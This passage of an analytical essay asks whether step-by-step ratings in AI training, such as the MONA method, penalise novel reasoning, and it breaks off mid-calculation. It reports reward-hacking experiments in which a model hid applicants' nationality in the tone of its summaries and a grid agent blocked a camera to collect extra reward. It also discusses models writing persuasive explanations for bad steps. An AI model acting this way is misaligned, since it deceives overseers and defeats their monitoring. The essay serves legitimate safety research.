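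| There is a penalty, but nobody knows whether it is a mistake | Fund a few rejected proposals at random and follow them | Gives the missing evidence directly | Takes years and many projects |

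## What a penalty on unfamiliar steps would do in training

If raters of an AI system's steps behave like the reviewers in the medical school contest, training could make the system more conventional. The argument has three parts:

1. Raters score each step by how promising it looks, before anyone knows how the work will end.
2. They give unfamiliar steps lower scores than familiar ones that would lead to success just as often.
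3. Training makes low-scoring steps rarer, so the system takes fewer unfamiliar steps than it should.

Developers decide whether raters judge steps in advance, and training is meant to make low-scoring behaviour rarer. But the claim that raters undervalue unfamiliar steps is inferred from grant review, and even the contest showed a penalty without establishing that it was a bias. The nearest direct evidence concerns whole chatbot answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that among equally correct answers, people preferred those with more typical wording.

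### Early work on step feedback

Researchers first compared step feedback with outcome feedback on school maths. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that a model trained to imitate worked solutions got 22.3% of answers wrong, and one trained only on final answers got 23.5% wrong. The models differed more in their reasoning. A faulty step appeared in 11.4% of the first model's correct answers and 19.8% of the second's, though these estimates are noisy.

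They also had annotators mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and trained a reward model (a model that predicts ratings) on the results. In one version of the training, the system wrote 96 candidates for each step, kept the one the reward model scored highest and continued from there. It got 12.9% of answers wrong, against 12.7% for a similar system whose reward model had learned from final answers. Choosing one step at a time barely raised the error rate, but school maths problems rarely require an unfamiliar approach.

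Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved to harder problems and collected about 800,000 step labels. Out of many solutions to each test problem, the one their reward model rated highest was correct 78.2% of the time. On recent science and maths exams, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The step-trained model also regularly picked out the rare correct solution when the system solved a problem only a few times in a hundred attempts. But the researchers did not use the ratings to train the system that wrote the solutions, so their results cannot show how the ratings would change what it writes.

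Later methods often don't use human raters. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, describes one in which a model continues from a step many times. The step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. Nobody's opinion of unfamiliar work affects that score, although a good step will still score badly if the model cannot use it. The concern about unfamiliar steps therefore applies mainly where there is no known answer and a person or model has to judge the step.

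### Rewarding a forecast instead of a result

MONA, the method Farquhar and colleagues proposed, relies on such judgement because it replaces later rewards with an overseer's forecast of how useful each step will be. Besides the programming experiment, they tested MONA on invented loan applications. A language model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern, and its decisions were nearly perfect. Under MONA, its decisions were about as accurate as cash flow alone allowed.

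The third experiment used a simulated grid in which an agent earns a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a block go in. An agent that planned far ahead obstructed the camera and pushed in two blocks, whereas the MONA agent pushed in one, as intended. When the researchers added random noise to the forecasts, the agent had to plan further ahead to do well, which also made cheating more likely. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reproduces this experiment and extends it to learned approval.

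These experiments do not measure what MONA would lose by rejecting good unfamiliar steps, because the strategies it avoided were all cheats. The noise in the grid was random, whereas a novelty penalty consistently lowers the ratings of unfamiliar steps. In the programming experiment, the rater gave a test full marks if it was valid and correct, so an unusual test had no obvious disadvantage. The loan experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of ratings, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it for doing so, and the results hardly changed.

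Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will miss some excellent strategies, but they prove that it can do more than copy its overseer. If training works perfectly and the forecast for each step equals what an expert would go on to achieve from there, the system will do at least as well as the expert. It can do better by taking steps the expert would not have thought of. If the forecasts instead equal what the best possible strategy would achieve, MONA finds an optimal strategy.

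Both proofs assume accurate forecasts. A novelty bias is an error in the forecast, so the proofs offer no protection against it.

How much unfamiliar work survives also depends on how the overseer makes the forecast. Farquhar and colleagues list several methods, roughly from safest to least safe. The right-hand column shows what each would mean for an unfamiliar step.

| How the overseer judges a step | When an unfamiliar step would do well |
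|---|---|
| Predicts the result of finishing the task personally | The overseer could make use of it |
| Predicts its value if the system carries on | The overseer can see why it helps |
| Asks a research team or prediction market | The stronger forecaster expects it to work |
| Finishes the task in a simulator | It works in the overseer's hands |
| Lets the system finish in a simulator | It works in the simulator |

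The methods lower in the table put a smaller penalty on both unfamiliar steps and cheating. A prediction market might forecast a high score without anyone noticing that the system would cheat to get it. When the researchers in the loan experiment based approval on the decisions of a frozen model that read the summaries, the hidden use of nationality returned.

### How far a penalty can push a step

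Developers often keep a model close to its starting behaviour during training, so that it doesn't lose abilities it already has. They do this by maximising:

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily it counts. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the standard solution to this problem:

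new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose a system takes an unfamiliar step 10% of the time and familiar ones the other 90%. Raters give the unfamiliar step 0.5 less, and β is 0.25. Its weight is then multiplied by exp(−0.5/0.25) = exp(−2) = 0.135, and its new probability is:

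(0.1 × 0.135) / (0.1 × 0.135 + 0.9) = 0.015

The system now takes the step about 1.5% of the time. The effect is greater for a route that needs three such steps in a row, whose probability falls from 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000, to about 3 in a million. In 10,000 attempts, the original system would try the route about ten times, while the trained one would probably never try it.

This calculation makes several assumptions:

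- All the familiar steps get the same rating.
- Each of the three unfamiliar steps starts at 10% and loses 0.5 points.
- Each step is trained only on its own rating, as in MONA.
- Training continues until it reaches the best solution. If it stops early, the probabilities may change less.
- The unfamiliar step is really as good as the others. If it is worth 0.5 less, training is right to make it rarer.

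A penalty of 0.5 is large if ratings run from 0 to 1, but a smaller penalty can have as much effect if β is also smaller. The table shows the same calculation with other values.

| Penalty | β | Probability of one unfamiliar step | Three-step route, per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5% | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 8.3% | 580 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 3.1% | 29 |
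| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.07% | 0.0004 |

The value of 0.25 is high compared with common practice. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested values from 0.001 to 0.3, and GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as commonly used. At 0.001, if two answers start equally likely and one gets 0.1 more reward, the formula makes that answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

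Raising β would protect unfamiliar steps but limit what the system learns. On one small maths task in the 2026 study, a model trained with β at 0.3 solved 21% of problems within eight attempts. A model trained instead with a method that replayed correct solutions from earlier in training solved 82%.

A high β also preserves only what the starting model did, which isn't necessarily what raters find familiar. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a system's distance from the starting model is not directly connected to how surprising its behaviour is.

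### What an outcome reward would do

Two routes that succeed equally often get the same average outcome reward. In the example, the three-step route would stay at 1 in 1,000 if every route always succeeded. If only the three-step route worked, and success earned a reward of 1, its weight would be multiplied by exp(1/0.25) = 54.6 and its probability would rise to about 5%.

Adding an outcome reward to the step ratings might not stop training from discouraging the route. If ordinary training adds up all the rewards, three penalties of 0.5 take 1.5 points from the route and success adds only 1. The route would end up with less reward than a familiar one that fails.

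However, outcome rewards do not encourage variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that when two correct answers earn the same reward, training with this formula never makes the rarer one as likely as the other. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a system towards fewer kinds of outcome. A system that becomes more conventional under step ratings might therefore have done so under an outcome reward too, so a developer would have to compare the two before attributing the change to the ratings.

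### Where step rating differs from grant review

Checking whether a step is correct can be much easier than forecasting a project's impact. An algebra teacher can confirm that an unexpected substitution is valid without knowing whether it will solve the problem. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators only to find mistakes, so an unusual but correct step should have passed. MONA's overseer has to forecast how useful a step will be, which is closer to a grant reviewer's task.

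A system might also reach an unusual result through a series of modest steps. In the medical school contest, reviewers preferred some novelty to almost none, so small departures might gain points. But this depends on what raters compare each step with. The twentieth step may differ little from the nineteenth and still belong to an approach nobody has seen before. Some ideas also cannot be divided into smaller steps. AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol, for example, was a single action.

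Raters may be able to ask an AI system to explain an unfamiliar step, whereas grant applicants often get no chance to answer reviewers before the decision. In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a system could devise a new strategy and explain to people why it would work. An overseer who understood the explanation could then approve a step that looked strange at first.

The system may learn to write persuasive explanations for bad steps. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that letting it explain itself can make cheating within a single step more likely. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models trained to score steps, which often give high marks to wrong steps that sound plausible. Explanations are most useful when they contain something the rater can check, such as a calculation or a test.

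Another difference is that a poor rating doesn't necessarily stop the work. A rejected project may never take place, but in MONA's programming experiment the system went on to write code whatever score its tests had received, so the developer can see where low-rated steps led. Under MONA, the overseer can't use those results when approving steps, but the developer could still use them to check the overseer for bias.

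### Why training could make a small penalty worse

Applicants respond to a penalty slowly and unevenly because they submit a limited number of proposals, often cannot tell whether novelty lowered their scores, and sometimes persist anyway, as Mario Capecchi did. In training, every rating affects the model, so even a pattern too small for any applicant to notice can change its behaviour.

Suppose ratings of similar steps vary at random with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar steps lose 0.05 points on average. The penalty is almost impossible to detect from a single rating. But the average of 10,000 ratings has a standard error of 0.01 (1/√10,000), so the penalty becomes easy to detect.

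A system also faces far more reviews than a proposal does. A task with 50 steps gets 50 ratings, and an approach that is unfamiliar throughout could lose points at every step. As training makes unfamiliar steps rarer, raters have fewer chances to learn which ones work.

Developers often train a reward model on human ratings and use it for most of the scoring, which adds another source of error. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines how models trained on people's preferences may exaggerate slight patterns in the data. A slight dislike of unfamiliar steps could grow in the same way.

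But a reward model's errors can also favour strange behaviour. According to *VeriGate* (2026), systems trained directly on such models' scores can exploit the models' quirks without reasoning any better. A system might discover bizarre steps that the reward model happens to score highly, and become less conventional but no more capable.

### Conventional steps and legible steps

A conventional step is close to what people have done before, while a legible step is easy for the rater to follow and check. The two often go together, but not always, as these examples show.

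| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Factorising a simple equation | A routine proof by cases that fills 40 pages |
| Novel | An unexpected substitution that makes every later line simple | AlphaGo's move |

The kind of penalty matters because it affects how a system can respond. If raters mark down steps they cannot follow, the system can keep its idea and break the step into smaller ones. If they mark down unfamiliar ideas however clearly the system presents them, it can raise its score only by choosing a different idea.

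Lightman and colleagues told labellers to accept a step only if its calculations were easy to verify, which meant rejecting even a correct step if it was too hard to check. They gave labellers the final answer but no worked solution, to avoid biasing them towards one route. Uesato and colleagues did show annotators a worked solution, which may have made other routes look more suspicious.

A commenter on the MONA blog post proposed penalising illegible steps openly. Raters would prefer several steps they understand to one leap they don't, even if both reach the same correct conclusion. The system would need more steps, but it would lose an idea only if nobody could break it down into steps that raters understand.

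A developer may accept that loss because raters who cannot follow a step cannot tell whether it is brilliant or a cheat. Suppose 90% of the high-scoring steps that raters don't understand are good and worth 10 points each, while the other 10% do hidden damage. If each harmful step does 50 points of damage, accepting all the steps gains an average of 4 points per step (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50). If each does 200, accepting them loses an average of 11, so it would be better to reject them all, even though most are good. This is why Farquhar and colleagues see MONA as a method for much more capable systems, whose mistakes could do far more harm.

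Developers may also have reason to accept losing some steps that are novel but legible. A series of unfamiliar steps can lead to situations that nobody has experienced, where even a rater who understands each step may misjudge its effects. Monitoring tools that developers have tested only on ordinary behaviour may fail there too. This is a good reason for caution when a system controls real equipment or money, but a poor one when it is solving a maths problem whose proof a computer can check. Uesato and colleagues similarly recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and step feedback elsewhere.

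## Evidence from language models as reviewers and as learners

The raters of an AI system's steps may be language models. The most direct way to test whether these raters penalise novelty would be to give them pairs of proposals that differ in novelty but not in quality. No published study appears to have done this. Researchers have instead studied what model reviewers reward in general and how well they recognise novelty.

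### A preference for familiar writing

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated a conference in which language models reviewed 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and 100 model-written papers on the same topics. A paper needed an average score of 6 out of 10 to be accepted. The reviewers accepted 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. The average scores for the two groups were close (6.21 and 5.94), so many papers must have been near the cutoff.

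The model-written papers were probably no better than the human ones. To save time, the researchers had the model predict the results of its experiments instead of running them. They also asked people to compare the 15 pairs in which the model reviewers had favoured the model-written paper by the largest margins. People preferred the human paper in 56.7% of their judgements and the model's in 33.3%. Choosing the pairs this way probably exaggerates how often people and model reviewers disagree.

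Li and colleagues also had a model reword human-written papers paragraph by paragraph without changing their content. When it had reworded 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, so the reviewers were responding partly to style. This preference for familiar writing is not a novelty penalty, because rewording could help routine and radical ideas equally.

The researchers also report that model reviewers undervalue work that experts consider valuable. After five rounds of revision, the model reviewers still rejected 5% of the human papers. But the real ICLR reviewers had given these papers only about 5 out of 10, and the conference had accepted just one, so experts had not valued them highly. Low-scoring human papers were more likely to discuss risks, bias or limitations. Among model-written papers, those with more negative words in the abstract scored higher, perhaps because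 their tone stayed positive. The problem seems to be that the model reviewers penalise criticism, which a paper can contain without being novel.

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, compared GPT-5-mini's ratings with those of human reviewers on 1,441 conference papers. To calibrate the model, they showed it, for each possible score, a paper that every human reviewer had given that score. The model still overrated papers that the human reviewers had rated low, though its ratings were closer to theirs on better papers.

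Even an unbiased second reviewer would produce some of this inflation. Papers with very low scores include some that drew unusually harsh reviewers, and a new reviewer would tend to rate those higher. But by the same reasoning, the model should rate the best papers lower than people did. If it did not, chance alone can't explain the pattern.

In the comments that accompanied the ratings, human reviewers emphasised the novelty of a study's design and the clarity of its presentation more than the model did, while the model concentrated on empirical rigour and technical implementation. A reviewer who pays little attention to novelty could disadvantage novel work without disliking novelty, because the work would lose credit that should offset its weaknesses. Gallo and Schmaling's human reviewers did something similar when an application had any weakness. However, Zhu and colleagues did not report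 whether the model gave lower ratings to more novel papers.

### Recognising what is new

A model can't reliably reward novelty that it can't recognise. *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,684 papers from a language-processing conference. Each model read a paper's description of its contribution, then wrote positive, neutral and negative comments on the contribution's novelty. Wu and colleagues compared these with the human reviewers' comments and concluded that current models have a limited understanding of scientific novelty.

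The task gave the models little to work with. They saw an average of about five sentences, all written by the authors, and had no earlier papers for comparison. One of the measures is also easy to satisfy for the wrong reasons:

agreement = 1 − (sum of the differences in shares)/2

Suppose 60% of the reviewers' comments are positive, 20% neutral and 20% negative, while the model's are 80%, 10% and 10%. The model's agreement score is 1 − (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.8. A model could score a perfect 1 by matching the reviewers' proportions while praising and criticising different things, so Wu and colleagues also measured whether it made the same points.

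Models do better when they can consult earlier work. Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, built a system that finds the 20 most relevant papers before it assesses a submission. The table compares its conclusions about the novelty of 182 ICLR submissions with those of human reviewers, and also gives results for a second human and for two systems that write complete reviews. Some comparisons did not fit any of the table's three columns.

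| Who assessed novelty | Same conclusion as the reviewer | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| System with literature search | 75.3% | 16.3% | 3.0% |
| Another human | 62.8% | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| DeepReviewer | 51.5% | 21.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenReviewer | 46.8% | 6.3% | 15.3% |

Two of the automated systems tended to find more novelty than the reviewers did, and one tended to find less. A funder therefore can't assume that a model reviewer will underrate novelty, or that a correction for one model will work for another.

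In the row for humans, one reviewer was the more favourable in 6.7% of cases and the other in 15.0%. These figures should be about equal if the two reviewers were interchangeable, so the procedure itself may push results in one direction. GPT-4.1 also produced the system's assessments, summarised the reviewers' scattered comments and judged whether the two agreed. A bias towards its own style of reasoning could inflate the 75.3%.

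*PRISM* checks reviewers' statements about novelty against earlier papers instead of treating the reviewers as the standard. On 600 conference papers, human reviewers averaged 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two automated reviewers averaged 0.79 and 0.77. Another system scored higher than the human reviewers. These gaps are small compared with the variation from one review to the next, which was about 0.2.

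A reviewer can correctly identify the most original proposal in a group and give it the lowest score because it is original.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on proposals, which are closer to unfinished steps than completed papers. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by the model Claude Opus 4.6. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least 2 points higher than the other on a 5-point scale.

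The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so 77% of the time. The test used only 92 pairs, so each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and even Fable 5 did only narrowly better than guessing. None of the other models did detectably better than guessing, and the lowest scored about 41%.

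The 77% comes from pairs selected for having a clear winner. Before any discussion or selection, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues used a model to classify 129 of the disagreements. In 23% of them, the researchers had different expectations about how a technique or an AI system would behave. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, and in 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. Misreading was one possible explanation for the penalty in the medical school contest, but Baig and colleagues do not report whether their researchers misread novel proposals more often.

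A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the models used little reasoning and had no web search. The schedule supports the first point, since the researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them. That is very little time to find out whether someone has already tried an idea.

The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions discouraged this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When the researchers hid the question, the average accuracy of five leading models on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. A bias like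 this could lower the rating of a novel step that approaches a task from an unexpected direction, because the step might seem not to address the task.

Baig and colleagues measured novelty rather than varying it. They asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel relative to the existing literature, and separately which was more important and which was easier to complete. They then calculated how closely these answers correlated with the overall choices of the models and of the researchers. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

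| Model | Novelty and its own choices | Novelty and researchers' choices | Importance and its own choices | Importance and researchers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | +0.12 | +0.36 | +0.75 | +0.23 |
| Opus 5 | −0.22 | +0.39 | +0.83 | +0.07 |
| Opus 4.8 | −0.04 | +0.51 | +0.74 | +0.09 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.01 | +0.36 | +0.56 | +0.07 |
| Kimi K3 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.18 |

The researchers tended to choose the proposal that the models considered more novel, but the models gave novelty almost no weight in their own choices.

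This is the most relevant evidence on model reviewers. It suggests that they give novelty less credit than experts do, but it does not show that they penalise novelty. Four of the five correlations with the models' own choices are close to zero. The exception, −0.22 for Opus 5, is borderline, because it would be uncertain by about 0.2 either way even if the 92 pairs were independent. They are not independent, because the same proposal can appear in up to ten of them.

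The researchers' apparent preference for novelty may have other causes. They also preferred proposals that the models considered harder to complete, with correlations between −0.29 and −0.42, so they may have been rewarding ambition. The scoring guide may also have led them to mark down anything that seemed generic, because it described a 1 as comparable to typical output from a language model and a 5 as comparable to a proposal from a full-time researcher. Quality was not held fixed either, so the more novel proposals may have been better.

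### When no human has had the same idea

Experts are not always so favourable to unusual proposals from models. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models read research published up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. In a blinded review, experts gave the worst assessments to model-written proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. The study interprets this as a sign that the ideas were weak rather than good opportunities that researchers had overlooked.

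That may well be right, because models can easily produce many odd ideas. But a group of experts with a novelty bias would have given the same assessments. The only way to tell whether the assessments were right or reflected such a bias is to carry out some of the unmatched proposals and see how they do.

The main score in *IdeaTaste* has a more serious problem if a developer uses it for training. It measures how closely a model's proposals match what a research community went on to do. A model would lose points for an excellent idea that nobody else had that year, so it would learn to predict the community rather than improve on it, even if no human rater disliked novelty.

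*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's EUREKA-Bench, in which a model has to invent methods for prediction problems in biology. The benchmark measures the methods' accuracy on data the model has not seen and grades their novelty separately. A researcher could come close to the missing test by using such results to find equally accurate methods that differ in novelty, then asking reviewers to score descriptions of them.

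Models have also done better when their ideas are tested and scored. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to correct faults such as deception in other models, and scored the results on safety benchmarks. On deception, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. The task differs from the one in *TASTE*, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model with poor judgement about proposals can still find good ones by trying them out.

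### Typical answers

The evidence on models as learners begins with the preference for typical wording that Zhang, Yu and colleagues found in *Verbalized Sampling*, which they call typicality bias. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability that it would come from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. They describe the bias like this:

rating = true quality + α × log(probability under the starting model) + noise

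If α is above zero, typical answers get extra credit. With the formula that links ratings to behaviour, this implies that for answers of equal quality:

new probability ∝ old probability^(1 + α/β)

Suppose people judge two answers equally good, and a model gives one 80% of the time and the other 20%, a ratio of 4 to 1. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the ratio becomes 16 to 1, so the rarer answer falls to about 6%. If α is five times β, the exponent is 6 and the ratio becomes 4,096 to 1, so the rarer answer practically disappears.

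A proposal's wording can be typical or odd whether its idea is radical or routine. The researchers matched the answers only on correctness, so the more typical ones may also have been clearer or better organised. People were also rating complete answers, not predicting where unfinished work would lead.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also found that much of the variety survives training. When they asked a model for several answers with the probability of each, rather than a single answer, its creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. A system whose usual behaviour has become conventional may therefore still be able to produce unusual approaches if someone asks for them in the right way. This helps less in a long task where the system chooses each step itself.

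Earlier evidence of lost variety comes from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), which compared models that had learned by imitating examples with models trained further on human preferences. The models trained on preferences handled unfamiliar requests better, but their answers to any one request were much more alike. The comparison cannot show whether the raters were responsible, because the two groups differed in training method as well as in whether they learned from ratings.

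### Narrowing without raters

Training on answers that a program can check removes the rater's taste from the reward. If variety falls anyway, something else must be contributing.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics and programming. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but when both had many attempts at each problem, the original models solved more overall.

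An example with two problems shows how both results can be true. The table gives the chance of solving each one.

| | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 256 attempts, before | 256 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem with a familiar solution | 30% | 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Problem with an unusual solution | 5% | 0.01% | Almost 100% | 2.5% |

The training raises average success on the first attempt from 17.5% to about 45%, but the system now almost never finds a solution that it used to find one time in 20.

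Other work shows that this loss is not inevitable and depends a good deal on how developers train with checkable answers. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a model for much longer on a wide range of tasks, with measures to keep it exploring. It then solved some problems that the original model could not solve even with many attempts. Replaying correct solutions from earlier in training, as in the 2026 study, also preserved much more of the model's ability to solve problems within several attempts.

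These studies mostly count the problems a system can solve, which only indirectly measures how many approaches it uses. A system could keep solving every problem while abandoning all but one method for each. Still, the studies weaken the inference from Kirk and colleagues' result that raters are biased, because some narrowing occurs even when the reward does not depend on style or novelty.

### The price of being easy to check

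Raters may also demand that steps, conventional or not, be legible. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the drawbacks this can have in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They had a large model write solutions to school maths problems and trained a smaller model, the verifier, to judge whether they were correct. The large model was rewarded in some rounds for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in others for wrong solutions that fooled it, which gave the verifier practice at spotting wrong solutions.

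As the researchers trained the model for legibility, people with limited time became better at checking its honest solutions. When the researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check, but its accuracy improved about twice as much as it did with legibility training.

So a demand for legible work can reduce performance even on simple problems, where a rater's dislike of new ideas should hardly matter. The experiment doesn't show that accuracy fell because the model gave up unusual methods. The model may have had to put effort into explanation, or the verifier may have rejected ordinary solutions that it was too weak to follow. A developer whose system gets worse under step ratings should therefore not assume that novelty bias is the cause. The loss could also be much larger or smaller on research problems.

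### An unexpected result in mathematics

In 2026, AI systems surprised experts in mathematics, which should rarely happen if training always makes these systems conventional. By July, for example, a counterexample found with Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. It held that another polynomial map can always reverse such a map if a certain quantity calculated from the original map's derivatives is the same nonzero number everywhere.

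Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, observed that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Without first having to find the idea promising, anyone can calculate the map's Jacobian determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output, which means the map has no inverse.

The result shows that current models can still make some unexpected discoveries after training. It is much weaker evidence about step ratings, because the counterexample alone does not show whether anyone rated intermediate steps during the model's training, or how a rater would have scored the steps that led to it. It also does not show how many other discoveries the model missed, since people hear about the successes but have no record of approaches that training made too rare for the model to try.

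A system that has lost most of its variety can also make such discoveries if it gets enough attempts and a reliable check. In the earlier example of a route with three unfamiliar steps, training on biased ratings cut the probability of taking the route from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in a million. In a million attempts, the system would still take it about three times on average, and a program that checked the answers could find those attempts. Without such a check, someone would have to pick out the three good attempts from the million using the same biased judgement that made them rare.

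## Testing and correcting step ratings

A developer can check a step's rating by having a computer return to the saved step and finish the work from there many times, which a funder cannot do to check a proposal's review scores. The share of these continuations that succeed is the step's realised value.

### Estimating what a step is worth

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to label steps in maths solutions without human raters. A model called the completer continued the solution several times from each step, and the researchers tried two labels. One was the share of continuations that reached the right answer. The other counted the step as good if at least one did.

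On 160 hand-labelled steps from school maths problems, the any-success label was right 86% of the time with four continuations, but less often with more, because extra attempts give the completer more chances to recover from a bad step. If it recovers from a mistake 10% of the time, at least one of 4 continuations will succeed 34% of the time, and at least one of 64 almost always will. The share of continuations that succeeded moved closer to the hand labels as the number of continuations increased, so it is the better choice for a test.

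The share is still only an estimate. If the continuations are independent, as *The Critical Horizon* (2026) assumes, its standard error is:

√(V(1 − V)/W)

V is the true value and W is the number of continuations. When V is 0.5, the error is 0.18 with 8 continuations and 0.06 with 64.

Later work found larger problems. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained models to find the first mistake in a solution, using labels from different sources. On a score out of 100 that combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, the model trained on labels from continuations got 40.1. The model trained on a model judge's labels for the same 860,000 solutions got 46.5, and the one trained on human labels for only 264,000 got 56.5. The researchers argue that continuations measure where a solution might end up, not whether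 the step is correct, because the model completing a solution can repair a wrong step or make a mistake after a right one.

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared any-success labels from seven completers with human labels and found only 61.0% to 66.5% agreement. A rater trained on such labels gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. Because a continuation can succeed by correcting a mistaken step, the researchers had a language model read each successful continuation and count it as a failure if it had explicitly corrected the step. This raised agreement to between 66.7% and 71.0%.

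Some of this criticism matters less for testing raters who forecast success, because a correct step that leads nowhere deserves a low forecast. But repaired mistakes still matter, because if unfamiliar steps are wrong more often and the completer repairs them, their realised values will be too high, and raters who rightly marked them down will look biased against them.

Continuations also take more work to run when a system acts on something outside its own text. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) estimated the value of repairs to a simulated computer network. Each continuation required rebuilding the network, recreating its faults and replaying every earlier action. Evaluating 102 actions took 544 continuations, even with only four from each state.

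### The test

1. Save points partway through many tasks whose results a program can check. At each point, collect possible next steps from the system as it was before training on the ratings, since training may already have made unfamiliar steps rare. Add some from other models and people.
2. Rewrite the steps in one plain style, then score their novelty against a large collection of earlier solutions. The measures for proposals need adapting so that they compare approaches. A second round with the original wording would show how much the wording adds.
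3. Run 64 continuations from each step. Count a continuation as a failure if it succeeded only by undoing the step.
4. Use the first 32 continuations to pair each unfamiliar step with a familiar one that starts from the same point and has a similar realised value.
5. Assign the scheme's usual raters at random, without telling them the novelty scores or results. No rater should see both steps in a pair. Ask what share of continuations will succeed, or convert the scheme's usual scale to that one using the familiar steps.
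6. Use the other 32 continuations to measure the difference in value that remains, and calculate:

bias = (unfamiliar rating − familiar rating) − (unfamiliar value − familiar value)

A negative result means that raters undervalue unfamiliar steps.

The continuations need splitting because pairing steps on noisy estimates can make accurate raters look biased. Suppose the true values of unfamiliar steps average 0.3 and those of familiar steps 0.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 8 continuations, an estimate of 0.5 for an unfamiliar step is probably too high, and steps with that estimate are really worth about 0.41 on average. Familiar steps with the same estimate are really worth about 0.54, so perfectly accurate raters would score the unfamiliar steps 0.13 lower. With 32 continuations the difference shrinks to about 0.05, and a second set of 32 can be used to measure it because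 that set played no part in the pairing.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests 200 pairs of steps with 20 raters, and four of them rate each step.

| | Unfamiliar | Familiar | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.41 | 0.55 | −0.14 |
| Average realised value | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.04 |
| Bias | | | −0.10 |

Unfamiliar steps deserved ratings 0.04 lower but got ratings 0.14 lower.

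The uncertainty comes from several sources. With 32 continuations per step, the difference in value within a pair has a standard error of about 0.125. If single ratings of a step vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of four has an error of 0.1, and the difference between two such averages has an error of 0.141. Suppose the bias itself also varies between pairs by 0.15. For 200 pairs, the standard error is then:

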